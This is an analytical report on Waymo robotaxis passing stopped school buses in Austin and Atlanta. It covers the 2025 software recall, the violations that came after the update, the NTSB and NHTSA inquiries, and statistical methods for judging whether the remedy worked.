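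The filing also lacks the numbers behind Waymo's decisions. The company referred to increased rates of illegal passes and to rates for human drivers, but gave no figures for either. It also did not say how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered.

Waymo wrote that the November software "also contains other enhancements to behavior around school buses", but did not describe them. These may have addressed some of the violations that the recalled defect does not explain. An investigator could not tell from the filing whether the hotfix or the other changes caused any drop in illegal passes after November 17, or whether Waymo had already tried to fix any kind of pass that continued.

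A week before the recall filing, NHTSA had asked Waymo for much of this material in a letter. The agency requested every test and simulation related to the behavior, with the "measures, metrics and criteria" Waymo used and the values it obtained. It also requested a dated description of every relevant change to the system since March 2020, including the software versions before and after each change. Waymo had until January 20, 2026, to answer.

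## Incidents after the update and the November 2026 recall query

By January 20, 2026, when Waymo's answers to NHTSA were due, cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded six more illegal passes. All six happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy across its fleet on November 17, 2025.

### The later violations in Austin

The first of the six incidents happened on December 1. The bus had its signals on for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, and the district said the update had not solved the problem. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the next four to December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* gives December 12 instead of December 13. The earlier date is more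 plausible for a school bus because December 13 was a Saturday.

Another violation occurred on January 14, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A seventh followed on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

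| Date | What happened | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2025 | A car passed a bus whose signals were on for nearly a minute | 20 |
| December 11 | A car passed a bus with its stop arms out | 21 |
| December 12 | A car passed a bus with its stop arms out | 22 |
| December 19 | A car drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus | 23 |
| January 12, 2026 | A car stopped, then drove on after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer | 24 |
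| January 14 | A car passed a bus on a special-needs route | 25 |
| March 25 | A car passed a bus while children were boarding | 26 |

The running total starts from the 19 violations the district had recorded by November 14. Most of the conflicting figures in the press differ because outlets were writing at different times. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* gave 20 in early December, and the district gave 24 in mid-January. Education Week's (2026) total of 23 was already out of date when it was published on January 29. The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the district had issued 25 tickets to Waymo by March 9.

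The Austin television station KXAN counted at least 22 violations on video, with children visible in seven, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026). This count may be lower than the district's 24 because it includes only violations caught on video. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) dates one violation to January 19, but that was Martin Luther King Jr. Day, when schools normally close, and the description matches the December 19 event.

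Education Week reported that the Atlanta school district's count rose from six in December to nine by late January. The district did not date the three additions, so some may be older incidents that were discovered later. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. The Los Angeles school district had no documented violations, but this is weak evidence that none occurred unless someone was looking for them.

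Pickford contrasted Waymo with human drivers, telling FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a school bus ticket in the autumn semester did not receive a second one. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, since a ticketed person usually drives one car and Waymo runs a whole fleet in the city. It is still partly fair because Waymo's cars share their software, so a correction made after the first ticket could have reached all of them.

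### What Waymo recorded in the parking lot

The district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for the early December session, which was meant to record how school buses appear to the cars' sensors. Waymo described it to FOX 7 Austin as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Warning lights may look or flash differently on buses from different manufacturers.

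Light patterns have little to do with the defect that Waymo recalled, in which the car stopped for the bus and then wrongly decided to clear the way. They matter if a car sometimes fails to recognize that a bus has its signals on, so Waymo's interest in them suggests that by December its engineers were also working on recognition. The recall filing does not mention that problem.

The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" after the session. This is only weak evidence that the session didn't help, because engineers have to label new recordings, use them to train or adjust the software, test the result and release it, and they could hardly have finished by December 11 or 12.

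A better reason for doubt is that the buses in the parking lot were not picking up children in traffic. The recordings could help a car tell a flashing light from a dark one, but they could not reproduce a child crossing the road or other drivers passing the bus. One maker's light pattern also does not seem to be the whole problem, because Thomas Built made the bus in the January 12 violation and International made the one in the January 14 violation.

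Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, told The Verge that the incidents had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture" and that she suspected many robotaxi companies of switching to end-to-end learning. Older driving systems used separate modules to detect objects, classify them and apply explicit safety rules. In end-to-end learning, one model turns sensor data into driving decisions based on patterns in large amounts of human driving.

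Koopman similarly expects a system that relies on end-to-end learning to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. A stop sign on a school bus, for example, means something different from one on a post, and drivers see it less often. He does not claim that this weakness caused the Austin violations.

Neither expert was commenting specifically on the parking lot session, but if they are right, more recordings would be only part of a solution. Engineers can read an explicit rule to check that it makes the car wait whenever the signals are on, but they can only measure how often a learned model waits. A model that imitates human drivers could also learn to pass school buses illegally, since human drivers often do.

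There is little evidence for this diagnosis. Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two approaches, but outsiders do not know the proportions. The recall filing attributes the defect to a new way of predicting what other road users will do, which is consistent with a shift toward learned components but does not prove one.

### The remote assistant's answer on January 12

Investigators have published a detailed account of only one violation after the update, the one on January 12. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so oncoming traffic also had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

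According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane between the bus and the waiting Waymo. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

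The November update could not have prevented the January 12 incident. It changed the planner, the part of the software that selects the car's actions based on the information it has, so that waiting for a bus with active signals took priority over clearing the way. The car did wait, but then drove on because a person told it that the signals were not active, so the rule about waiting no longer applied.

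Even in good light, the car could not determine whether the signals were on, and the agent, whose job was to settle the question, got it wrong. The NTSB has not yet explained why. The passing cars may have blocked part of the view, or the agent may have taken them as a sign that the bus was not loading.

Waymo could retrain its agents or have a second person confirm such answers without changing the car's software. It could also program the car to stay where it is whenever its sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replies. That would protect against a wrong "No", but the car could then get stuck behind a bus with a jammed stop arm or in front of something it mistook for a stop arm, which are the kinds of cases companies employ remote assistants to handle.

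The January 12 event is also hard to classify. In its recall filing, Waymo described the defect as cars that had stopped for a school bus and "would proceed again" before the bus turned off its signals. The event fits that description exactly, but its cause was different. It would count as a failure of the remedy if investigators classified incidents by what the car did rather than by cause.

Resimulation would not establish whether the software works, because the result depends on which answer from the agent the engineers use in the replay. If the agent had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have remained stopped, and the same software would appear to work.

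Remote assistance probably does not explain all the later violations. In one of the December videos, according to Particle.news, a car slowed but never fully stopped as an adult and a child crossed. A car waiting for an agent's reply would normally be standing still. Neither Waymo nor the investigators have made public the cause of the December 1, January 14 and March 25 violations.

### The NTSB investigation and Waymo's later changes

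The NTSB opened its investigation into how Waymo's cars interact with school buses that are loading and unloading students on January 23, 2026, Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported. The agency determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, which companies and regulators may ignore. It cannot order a recall or restrict a fleet. Waymo and the Austin school district are both parties to the investigation.

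The account of the January 12 incident comes from the NTSB's preliminary report of March 3. The agency later added the March 25 violation to the same investigation but had published no further findings by September. Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, between January 2027 and January 2028. NHTSA may therefore have to finish its own inquiry without that report. Koopman thinks the NTSB's work is valuable mainly because it can teach other companies lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep secret.

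Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company was evaluating each school bus incident and developing fixes, some of which were already in the software, The Verge reported. Peña did not commit Waymo to staying away from school buses in the meantime.

These later fixes make the November remedy harder to judge. In December 2025, Waymo's cars were running the software described in the recall, perhaps with small changes, but by April 2026 they were running something newer. If illegal passes became rarer in between, the later fixes could be the reason. Outsiders cannot tell, because Waymo has not published what each fix changed or when it reached the fleet.

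### Query RQ26006

NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ26006, on November 6, 2026, and announced it three days later. It closed the preliminary evaluation in the same week, after almost 13 months; the target was eight.

The agency wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses with their lights flashing or stop arms out. "A majority" of those identified during the preliminary evaluation happened after November 17, 2025. The query aims to assess whether the remedy was adequate and to find the causes of the later incidents.

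The two aims could produce different answers. If NHTSA finds that every later incident came from a wrong reply by remote assistance, the update would have removed the cause that Waymo identified, but cars would still be passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's summary suggests that it will look at the behavior as well as the cause. It describes the recall as addressing the risk of driving past stopped school buses, and the remedy as making sure that the car "appropriately will remain stationary", which the car on January 12 did not do.

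NHTSA published a short opening document with the query that includes a table of incident reports. The agency marked the number supplied by the manufacturer and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026). Readers know that more than half of the incidents came after the update, but not how many incidents there were.

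NHTSA withheld similar information in a query it had opened two weeks earlier into a software remedy for rear-view cameras that freeze in Ford Maverick pickup trucks. It published the number of owner complaints received after the remedy (five) but not the number of failures Ford had reported. Those complaints at least came from people who noticed the fault in their own vehicles. Waymo's cars have no owners outside the company who could complain, so the manufacturer's number is likely to be the more important one.

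As of December 2, 2026, NHTSA's record of the query showed no activity after the opening day, and the agency had not published a new information request to Waymo. If NHTSA meets its eight-month target, it will finish the query in early July 2027.

### Why the published counts differ

Press reports on the query gave two figures, 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. None of these 25 violations came after the update. The Austin figure comes from the district's letter of November 20, 2025, before the update was complete, and the six Atlanta violations also predate its completion. A reader could easily conclude otherwise from the Claims Journal article, which published both figures and also reported that most incidents had happened after the remedy. By November 2026, both totals were many months out of date.

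The old figures allow a rough estimate of how many incidents NHTSA is withholding. If the agency counted all 25 of these earlier violations, it needs at least 26 later ones to make a majority. The public record contains seven in Austin after November 17 and at most three in Atlanta. NHTSA would then know of at least 16 incidents that the public does not, most likely from Waymo, which had to give the agency its own records. The estimate would be too high if NHTSA left out some of the 25, for example because it had no video of them, and too low if Waymo also reported earlier incidents that the districts had missed.

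NHTSA had almost a year to learn of incidents after the update, while the faulty release was in use for about three months. The fact that most of the incidents came after the update is therefore not evidence that the cars became worse.

In the opening document, NHTSA gives a third number, listing eight traffic citations from the Austin district under "other" incidents. Bot Mutiny could not explain why this differs from the 19 in the press. The agency may have listed only citations for violations after the update, which would be the seven with public dates plus one that no outlet reported. But this is a guess, and NHTSA has not said how it chose them.

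### Which cars the query covers

The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The recall covered 3,067, or 172 more. NHTSA has not explained the difference, but Waymo may have taken some cars out of service over the year.

Many newer cars appear to be outside the query. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 fifth-generation systems over a different defect, according to an NHTSA notice, which is 976 more than the query covers. This fits with *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, in which St-Pierre (2026) estimates that the query covers nearly three quarters of the fleet. The remaining fifth-generation cars probably entered service after the update and so never ran the faulty release. Waymo also had cars with a sixth-generation system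 by April 2026, according to an NHTSA recall report, and these seem to be outside the query too.

This boundary makes less sense for a software recall than for a recall of physical parts, where a car built later with a sound part has nothing to repair. A fifth-generation car that joined the fleet in March 2026 was not under recall, but it presumably ran the same software as the cars that were. If it passed a school bus illegally, the incident would be just as informative about the remedy. NHTSA has not stated whether it will count such incidents. The question will matter more if Waymo expands to 20,000 cars, as it reportedly plans to.

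### Waymo's reply

Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre reported that the company also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that a company can keep updating.

In January, according to Education Week, Peña repeated the company's claim that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, and added that they safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo, which had been the first to stop.

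The absence of citations is Waymo's best evidence. Austin's cameras recorded 19 violations between mid-August and mid-November 2025. Waymo says it received no school bus citations from Austin or anywhere else in almost the same weeks of 2026, although its national fleet had grown. Unless the district had stopped using its cameras or Waymo had greatly reduced its driving near school buses, the cars had probably become much better at waiting for stopped school buses. The Austin district issues the tickets and could quickly contradict Waymo's claim if it were false.

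The lack of citations is limited evidence, however. A car passed an Austin bus on March 25, so the period without citations began at the end of that month at the earliest, and summer vacation takes up more than two months of it. A citation also requires a camera or a witness. If NHTSA really knows of at least 16 incidents that never became public, many illegal passes go without a ticket, and some may have happened since March.

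More importantly, the claim concerns the software Waymo uses now, while the query concerns the remedy it finished installing in November 2025. The company received citations for four months after that. If Waymo's cars now stop reliably because of changes it made in 2026, children in Austin are safer, but the original remedy was incomplete. NHTSA could then ask why Waymo did not report the later changes as a recall, as it asked Tesla in 2021 about an Autopilot update.

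Waymo probably wants to discuss the recall process because a company that improves its software every few weeks cannot easily decide which improvements correct a safety defect and which are ordinary development. If it issued a separate recall for each one, the public would soon learn very little from recalls. But Koopman asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company says it has fixed a problem, after earlier fixes have failed.

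In the school bus case, NHTSA can get part of the answer from the software versions it requested in December 2025. If Waymo also supplies the versions for the later incidents, investigators can sort the incidents by version and see whether the illegal passes stopped after a particular release.

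## Measuring whether the school bus update worked

To estimate how likely an illegal pass was under each software release, investigators need both the number of incidents that occurred under that release and the number of stopped school buses the cars met while running it.

### Violations per encounter

The most useful measure is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of encounters with a stopped school bus. If a fleet makes 10 illegal passes in 10,000 encounters one autumn and 10 in 40,000 the next, the risk per encounter has fallen by three quarters.

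The violation rate depends on what counts as an encounter. Oncoming traffic on a divided highway is often not required to stop, and a car boxed in behind a bus cannot pass it. Including such cases would lower the rate without making anyone safer.

Miles are easier to count, but a car on a freeway at midnight has no school bus to pass, so adding night service would lower a fleet's rate of illegal passes per mile even if the software had not improved. Deaths and injuries are too rare to use as the measure, which leaves illegal passes. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses nationwide between 2014 and 2023, according to NHTSA figures quoted by FOX 7 Austin.

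Illegal passes are also rare. Waymo has mentioned "thousands" of school bus encounters a week nationally but has not published a number. If there were 2,000 a week, 12.4 weeks would include about 24,800 encounters. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations by mid-November 2025, which would be about one per 1,000 encounters. The real rate was probably higher, because the encounters are national and the violations come from only two cities. Even so, a test of the update needs thousands of encounters.

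### What NHTSA requested in December 2025

In its December 3, 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for most of the information an investigator would need to calculate such a rate and find out why each pass happened.

| NHTSA's request | What investigators could do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Number of stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered | Calculate a rate instead of a count |
| Software and hardware version at each incident | Separate incidents before and after the update, even during the staged release |
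| How Waymo first learned of each incident | Estimate how many incidents went unnoticed |
| Video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after | Check whether the signals were on and whether the car stopped first |
| Video of any remote assistance | Identify wrong answers by people |
| The car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, synchronized with the video | Test Waymo's explanation of the defect |

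The planned paths may be the most informative item. If the recalled defect caused a pass, the recording should show a plan to wait, then a prediction that the driver of the bus or another priority vehicle wanted to move, and then a change of plan. If the car never planned to wait, the problem was different, probably a failure to recognize the bus or its signals. If the plan changed just after a reply from remote assistance, the reply is the likely cause. Investigators could sort the later incidents this way without reading Waymo's code, but they would depend on Waymo to provide accurate recordings.

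In its letter, NHTSA asked for one total of encounters per vehicle, covering the vehicle's whole time on public roads, and did not define "encountered". A lifetime total cannot be divided into encounters before and after November 17, so it cannot show whether the rate changed. NHTSA also asked only about incidents up to the date of the letter, 16 days after Waymo finished the update. Austin's cameras recorded one violation in that time. NHTSA must have learned of most later incidents in some other way. For the recall query, it will need encounter counts broken down by date or software version.

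### Who notices an illegal pass

In Austin, a suspected violation goes through several checks before it becomes a citation. The system on the bus selects footage that appears to show a violation and sends it to the contractor, BusPatrol. Staff there remove clips they think do not meet the legal definition, and the district's police make the final decision. This process is good at preventing false accusations, but it can also miss real violations. It works least well for passes that begin before the stop arm is fully out, which NHTSA's definition of the behavior includes.

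Waymo's own monitoring catches some passes that nobody reports, including the first event in the Waymo recall filing. But a search of the cars' logs may miss passes where the software did not recognize the bus or concluded that its signals were off, because the log might show a legal pass. After the remote assistant's wrong "No" on January 12, 2026, for example, the car presumably had no reason to record a violation. The same mistake could also remove the event from the count of encounters, so it would not appear in the rate at all.

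The district and Waymo could avoid this by matching the times and locations at which each bus extended its stop arm with the times and locations of each Waymo car. This would list every encounter, whether or not the car recognized the bus, and someone could then watch the video of each one.

A simpler method, capture-recapture, estimates the total number of violations from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Suppose bus cameras find 20 violations, Waymo's monitoring finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The cameras caught half of the violations that Waymo found. If they also caught half of all violations, the total is about 40, including five that neither method caught. The estimate assumes that the two methods miss violations independently. Both probably catch the most obvious ones, which would make the estimate too low. NHTSA asked for citations and field reports separately, so it may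 be able to try this calculation.

### Austin's violations before and after the update

Without encounter counts, outsiders can only compare violations per week. By Austin ISD's count, the rate before the update was 1.5 a week (19 in about 12.4 weeks). The period from the end of the update to mid-January had about six school weeks, excluding Thanksgiving and the winter break. At the earlier rate, the cameras would have recorded about nine violations in that time.

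By January 12 they had recorded five. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events, gives a 12% chance of five or fewer when the average is nine. The January 14 violation that the NTSB identified brings the total to six, and the chance of six or fewer is about 21%. A drop this large could easily have happened even if the update had done nothing.

Six violations in six weeks could also have happened if the update had worked quite well. That rate is about a third below the old one, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 80% to a rise of about 70%. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January that it had seen "material improvement". It may have been right based on its own data, but Austin's counts were too small to confirm it.

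The district had stronger support for its claim that the update had not solved the problem, because a single later violation shows that illegal passes had not ended. Showing that they had become less frequent requires a rate and a fairly large number of events.

### What "a majority" could mean

NHTSA reported that a majority of the incidents came after the update, but did not give the exact share or the date it stopped counting. The significance of that majority depends heavily on both.

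For illustration, suppose all the earlier incidents happened in the nine weeks from mid-September, when the faulty release reached most of the fleet, to the end of the update. The table shows how the weekly rate would have changed if 60% or 80% of all incidents came after the update ended.

| School weeks counted after the update | Approximate end of count | If 60% came after | If 80% came after |
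|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | End of January 2026 | Up 69% | Up 350% |
| 18 | Mid-April 2026 | Down 25% | Up 100% |
| 36 | Early November 2026 | Down 62% | No change |

If 60 of 100 incidents happened after the update, for example, the 40 earlier ones happened over nine weeks, or 4.4 a week. The later rate would be 1.7 a week, a large improvement, if the other 60 were spread over 36 weeks, but 7.5 a week if they all happened within eight. All of these results are consistent with what NHTSA has published.

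The calculation also treats every school week as equal. If the cars met twice as many buses each week after the update, a rate per encounter based on the weekly figures alone would be double the true rate for that period. NHTSA may also have looked harder for incidents after opening its investigation, which would raise the later figures.

### No citations since March

Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026 is easier to interpret, because the "rule of three" gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that has not been observed. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. This bound is the largest probability *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of no events. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

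There were about 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November. For Austin, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 violations a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. If the citations are a fair record, the rate in Austin has therefore fallen by at least 90%.

The same method gives an upper bound on the national violation rate per encounter. At an assumed 2,000 encounters a week, there would be 40,000 encounters in 20 weeks, and the bound would be one violation in about 13,000. But most cities do not have cameras on every bus. If only one illegal pass in ten led to a citation, the 40,000 encounters would count as only 4,000, and the bound would be one in about 1,300.

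Several other assumptions matter:

- Austin's cameras and Waymo's driving near school buses must have stayed much the same. If Waymo had halved its driving at those times, the bound for Austin would double to 0.3 a week.
- The violations must be independent. Waymo's cars share software, so one awkward bus stop could produce several violations in a month and then none once its route changes.
- Waymo chose to start the period after its last known citation. Every record has a quiet period after its most recent event, so this choice makes the result look a little better than it should.

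Even with these reservations, 20 clean school weeks are much stronger evidence than the six weeks after the update, though about newer software.

### Replaying recorded encounters

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes resimulation as common industry practice. Engineers do not need a new road test for every release if they have validated the replay method and only the software has changed.

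Waymo could have replayed the 12 cited events using the August and November releases. If the replay is accurate, the August release should pass the bus again. If it does not, the replay is missing something that mattered on the road, and a good result from the November release is weak evidence that the update worked. Waymo could also have replayed thousands of encounters in which the cars had waited properly, to see whether the November release had introduced new mistakes. Both releases would be tested on the same buses, so differences in exposure could not distort the comparison.

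The recording becomes less useful once the new software makes a different decision. In a typical violation, the car stopped for a few seconds and then drove past the bus, so its cameras recorded the rest of the scene from a moving car. The updated car should still be standing in front of the bus, perhaps for another minute, and no recording shows what it would have seen. The replay can show that the car does not set off when the old one did, but not that it keeps waiting until the stop arm folds in.

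Other road users cause a similar problem. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a common setup in which they repeat their recorded movements while the software under test plans a new path. On January 12, another car followed the Waymo past the bus. If the Waymo waited in a replay, that car would hit it or drive through it.

To continue beyond the recording, engineers need a simulator that generates the missing views and reactions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of differences between simulation and real driving, warns that a simulator can match recorded observations and still be wrong once the car leaves its recorded path. *RECAST* (2026), for example, tested the same planning software with another vehicle cutting in, approaching from the opposite direction or standing still, and the results differed depending on the method used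 to draw that vehicle. A simulated school bus with slightly unrealistic warning lights could make the driving software look better or worse than it is.

Checking the simulator against reality is also difficult because a real encounter has only one outcome. Nobody can observe what would have happened at the Austin bus stop if the car had waited. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) avoids this problem by using CARLA, a driving simulator in which researchers can rerun a scene and change only the car's action. The reruns provide correct answers to compare predictions with, but only for the simulated world.

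The survey advises keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to train or calibrate the system. If Waymo's engineers wrote the hotfix while studying a set of violations, success on those violations would be the minimum to expect. Some of the test recordings should come from events the engineers had not seen.

### Testing a release before it reaches the fleet

In the August 2025 release, a new prediction method made an older feature behave incorrectly. Regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change to check that everything still works, is supposed to catch this kind of problem.

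Rerunning every test after an update takes time, so developers look for shortcuts. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, studied one for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They created 224 simulated tests from seven vehicles and 22 driving scenarios, which took about 59 hours to run. Before an update, they measured how close the car came in each test to breaking a safety rule, such as staying at least 20 meters behind the vehicle ahead. After the update, they ran the tests with the narrowest margins first and skipped some tests in which different vehicles had behaved similarly.

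For some updates, skipping tests saved up to about four hours and still found 95.6% of the failing tests. Averaged over all five updates, it saved up to 3.3 hours and found 78.8%. Saving three hours does not seem worth missing about one failure in five. The ranking also worked less well after large structural changes, because the old margins no longer predicted which tests would fail. A new method for predicting other road users' intentions could well be such a change. If Waymo's cars had passed every school bus test by a wide margin before August, this kind of ranking would have put those tests near the end of the list. Bombarda and colleagues tested driver assistance functions, so their percentages may not apply to a driverless car.

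*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company sets performance criteria before it launches a new software version and delays the launch if the software is not ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains one of the tests. Waymo runs each candidate release through simulated scenarios and scores it for collisions and serious injuries, so a car that illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone could get a perfect score.

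Collision avoidance was only part of the process. Waymo's *safe to deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approval guidelines in more detail. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, co-wrote the paper. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) reprints the company's view that no single metric or method can evaluate safety, and that monitoring must catch new risks after deployment.

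The company published this two months before the faulty release. Its approval process did not stop that release, but its monitoring found the defect on the road after at least 12 citations. NHTSA could use the test results it requested to judge whether the approval process tested the software around school buses well enough.

### Parking lots and test tracks

A test with a real car and a real bus avoids unrealistic images. Engineers can switch the lights on and off, change the angle and repeat the same approach. The main limitation is that they can make relatively few attempts.

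If each of the two cars in Waymo's four-hour session with Austin's buses had approached a bus every five minutes, the session would have produced 96 encounters. By the rule of three, even zero failures would show only that the failure rate was below about 3%. At 2,000 encounters a week, a 3% failure rate would mean 60 illegal passes.

A track test is therefore much better at finding a common fault than at confirming that a rare one has been fixed. It could quickly reveal, for example, that the cars have trouble with one manufacturer's lights, but it would probably miss a wrong prediction that occurs once in 1,000 encounters unless engineers already knew which conditions cause it and could recreate them.

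### Using a staged release as an experiment

For 12 days in November 2025, Waymo ran some cars on the old software and others on the new, in the same cities and during the same school weeks. Comparing these two groups is better than comparing results before and after the update, because weather, bus routes and camera settings affect both groups. If Waymo had chosen the first cars to update at random, the release would have been close to a controlled experiment.

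The small number of violations is again the problem. At Austin's old rate, the whole local fleet would have produced two or three in 12 days. If half the cars had the new software for all 12 days, even a perfect update would prevent only one or two violations, which an investigator could not distinguish from luck. The updated half would need about four weeks without a violation before an investigator could use the rule of three to show any improvement. During those weeks, Waymo would knowingly leave the defect in the other half of the fleet.

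Waymo could learn more quickly whether the update worked from its complete logs, which cover every city and include encounters that never led to a citation. It could also count the times a car began to move and then stopped again, since these are probably more common than completed passes. An outside investigator would need Waymo's data to do either.

### Comparisons with human drivers

By mid-January, Austin ISD had recorded more than 7,000 violations, 24 of them by Waymo cars. Travis Pickford of the district's police conceded that Waymo's share, about 0.3%, "does seem like a small drop in the bucket".

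Waymo's share of the violations means little unless we know what share of the vehicles that met stopped school buses in Austin were Waymo's. If it was 0.1%, Waymo's cars broke the law about three times as often as other vehicles, but if it was 1%, they did so about a third as often. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that figure.

The total for human drivers is also uncertain. School Transportation News reported that since the district installed its cameras, violations had fallen from 10,000–12,000 a year to a little over 7,000. But the police mailed more than 6,700 citations in the first few months of the 2025–26 school year. If the 7,000 covers only half a year, violations have not fallen.

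Pickford's statistic that about 98% of ticketed people did not get a second ticket in the same semester does not show that people learn from tickets, because the figure would be about as high if they learned nothing. If 7,000 tickets fell entirely at random on 500,000 drivers, more than 99% of the people ticketed would receive only one, because any one driver seldom gets a ticket.

The same is true of individual Waymo cars. If 24 violations fell at random on a local fleet of, say, 200 cars, about 94% of the cited cars would have only one citation each. In a car-by-car count, the fleet would seem to have improved, although all the cars would be making the same mistakes as before.

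Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure is important for general safety, but it does not measure how often the cars pass school buses. Waymo has not published the rates behind its separate claim about school buses.

Video allows a more direct comparison, and Education Week reported that some of the recordings show human drivers passing buses alongside the automated cars. But people are reviewing these recordings because a Waymo broke the law in them, and they may come from stops where the bus is unusually hard to see. A fair comparison would count every vehicle that met a stopped bus on the same routes, including those that waited. Austin's cameras could probably provide this data if the district kept a sample of all stops rather than only suspected violations.

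Even then, a good result would not settle the recall query, because Waymo's cars could illegally pass school buses less often than people do while the defect remained in their software. A shared defect also differs from human carelessness, since one faulty release can make every car in the fleet more likely to break the law in the same week.

### Which release solved the problem

The public record suggests that the biggest improvement came in January, after the November update. Austin's cameras recorded six violations in the first six school weeks after Waymo finished installing the update. They seem to have recorded none in the next seven, because the total was 25 on January 14 and, according to Pickford, still 25 on March 9. If the rate had been constant over all 13 weeks, the chance of all six violations falling in the first six weeks would have been about 1%. The true chance is somewhat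 higher, because the dividing line was chosen using the same data, but a real change in January seems likely.

Later software is a plausible reason for fewer citations, since Waymo had added more school bus fixes by February. But the company could also have retrained its remote assistants or sent fewer cars past busy bus stops. Any of these changes would reduce citations without showing that the remedy in the recall filing was adequate.

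To separate these effects, investigators could ask Waymo to run the November software on recordings from 2026. If the November software would have driven past buses that the newer software waits for, the later changes were necessary. If both versions wait, the improvement probably came from something else, such as remote assistance.

Waymo began another recall update on June 16, 2026, for a defect unrelated to school buses, so the cars that drove past Austin's schools that autumn had different software from those of the spring. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* recommends reconsidering earlier evidence for any safety claim that an update affects. Under that recommendation, Waymo would repeat its school bus tests whenever it changes how the cars recognize buses, predict traffic or decide when to move.

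## Waymo's gate collisions and Cruise's hard braking: two inquiries closed after software recalls

Before NHTSA opened the school bus query, it had closed several inquiries into driverless cars after the companies updated their software and filed recalls. Two of these inquiries show what evidence the agency has accepted. They concerned Waymo cars that drove into gates, chains and other objects, and cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, that braked hard without good reason.

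| | Waymo, PE24016 | Cruise, PE22014 |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry opened | May 13, 2024 | December 12, 2022 |
| Known at opening | 22 incidents, including 17 crashes | 3 rear-end crashes |
| Updates complete | June 6, 2024 (poles); December 26, 2024 (gates and chains) | May 13, 2024 |
| Recalls filed | June 10, 2024 (672 vehicles); May 12, 2025 (1,212 vehicles) | August 9, 2024 (1,194 vehicles) |
| Known at closing | 367 incidents, including 109 crashes; 1 injury | 7,632 hard-braking events, 10 crashes, 4 injuries |
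| Inquiry closed | July 25, 2025 | August 20, 2024 |

### A utility pole, then gates and chains

NHTSA's *Investigation* (2024), which opened the Waymo inquiry, lists collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, as well as cars that drove in opposing lanes near oncoming traffic or entered construction zones. Ten days later, in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), NHTSA told Waymo that several cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

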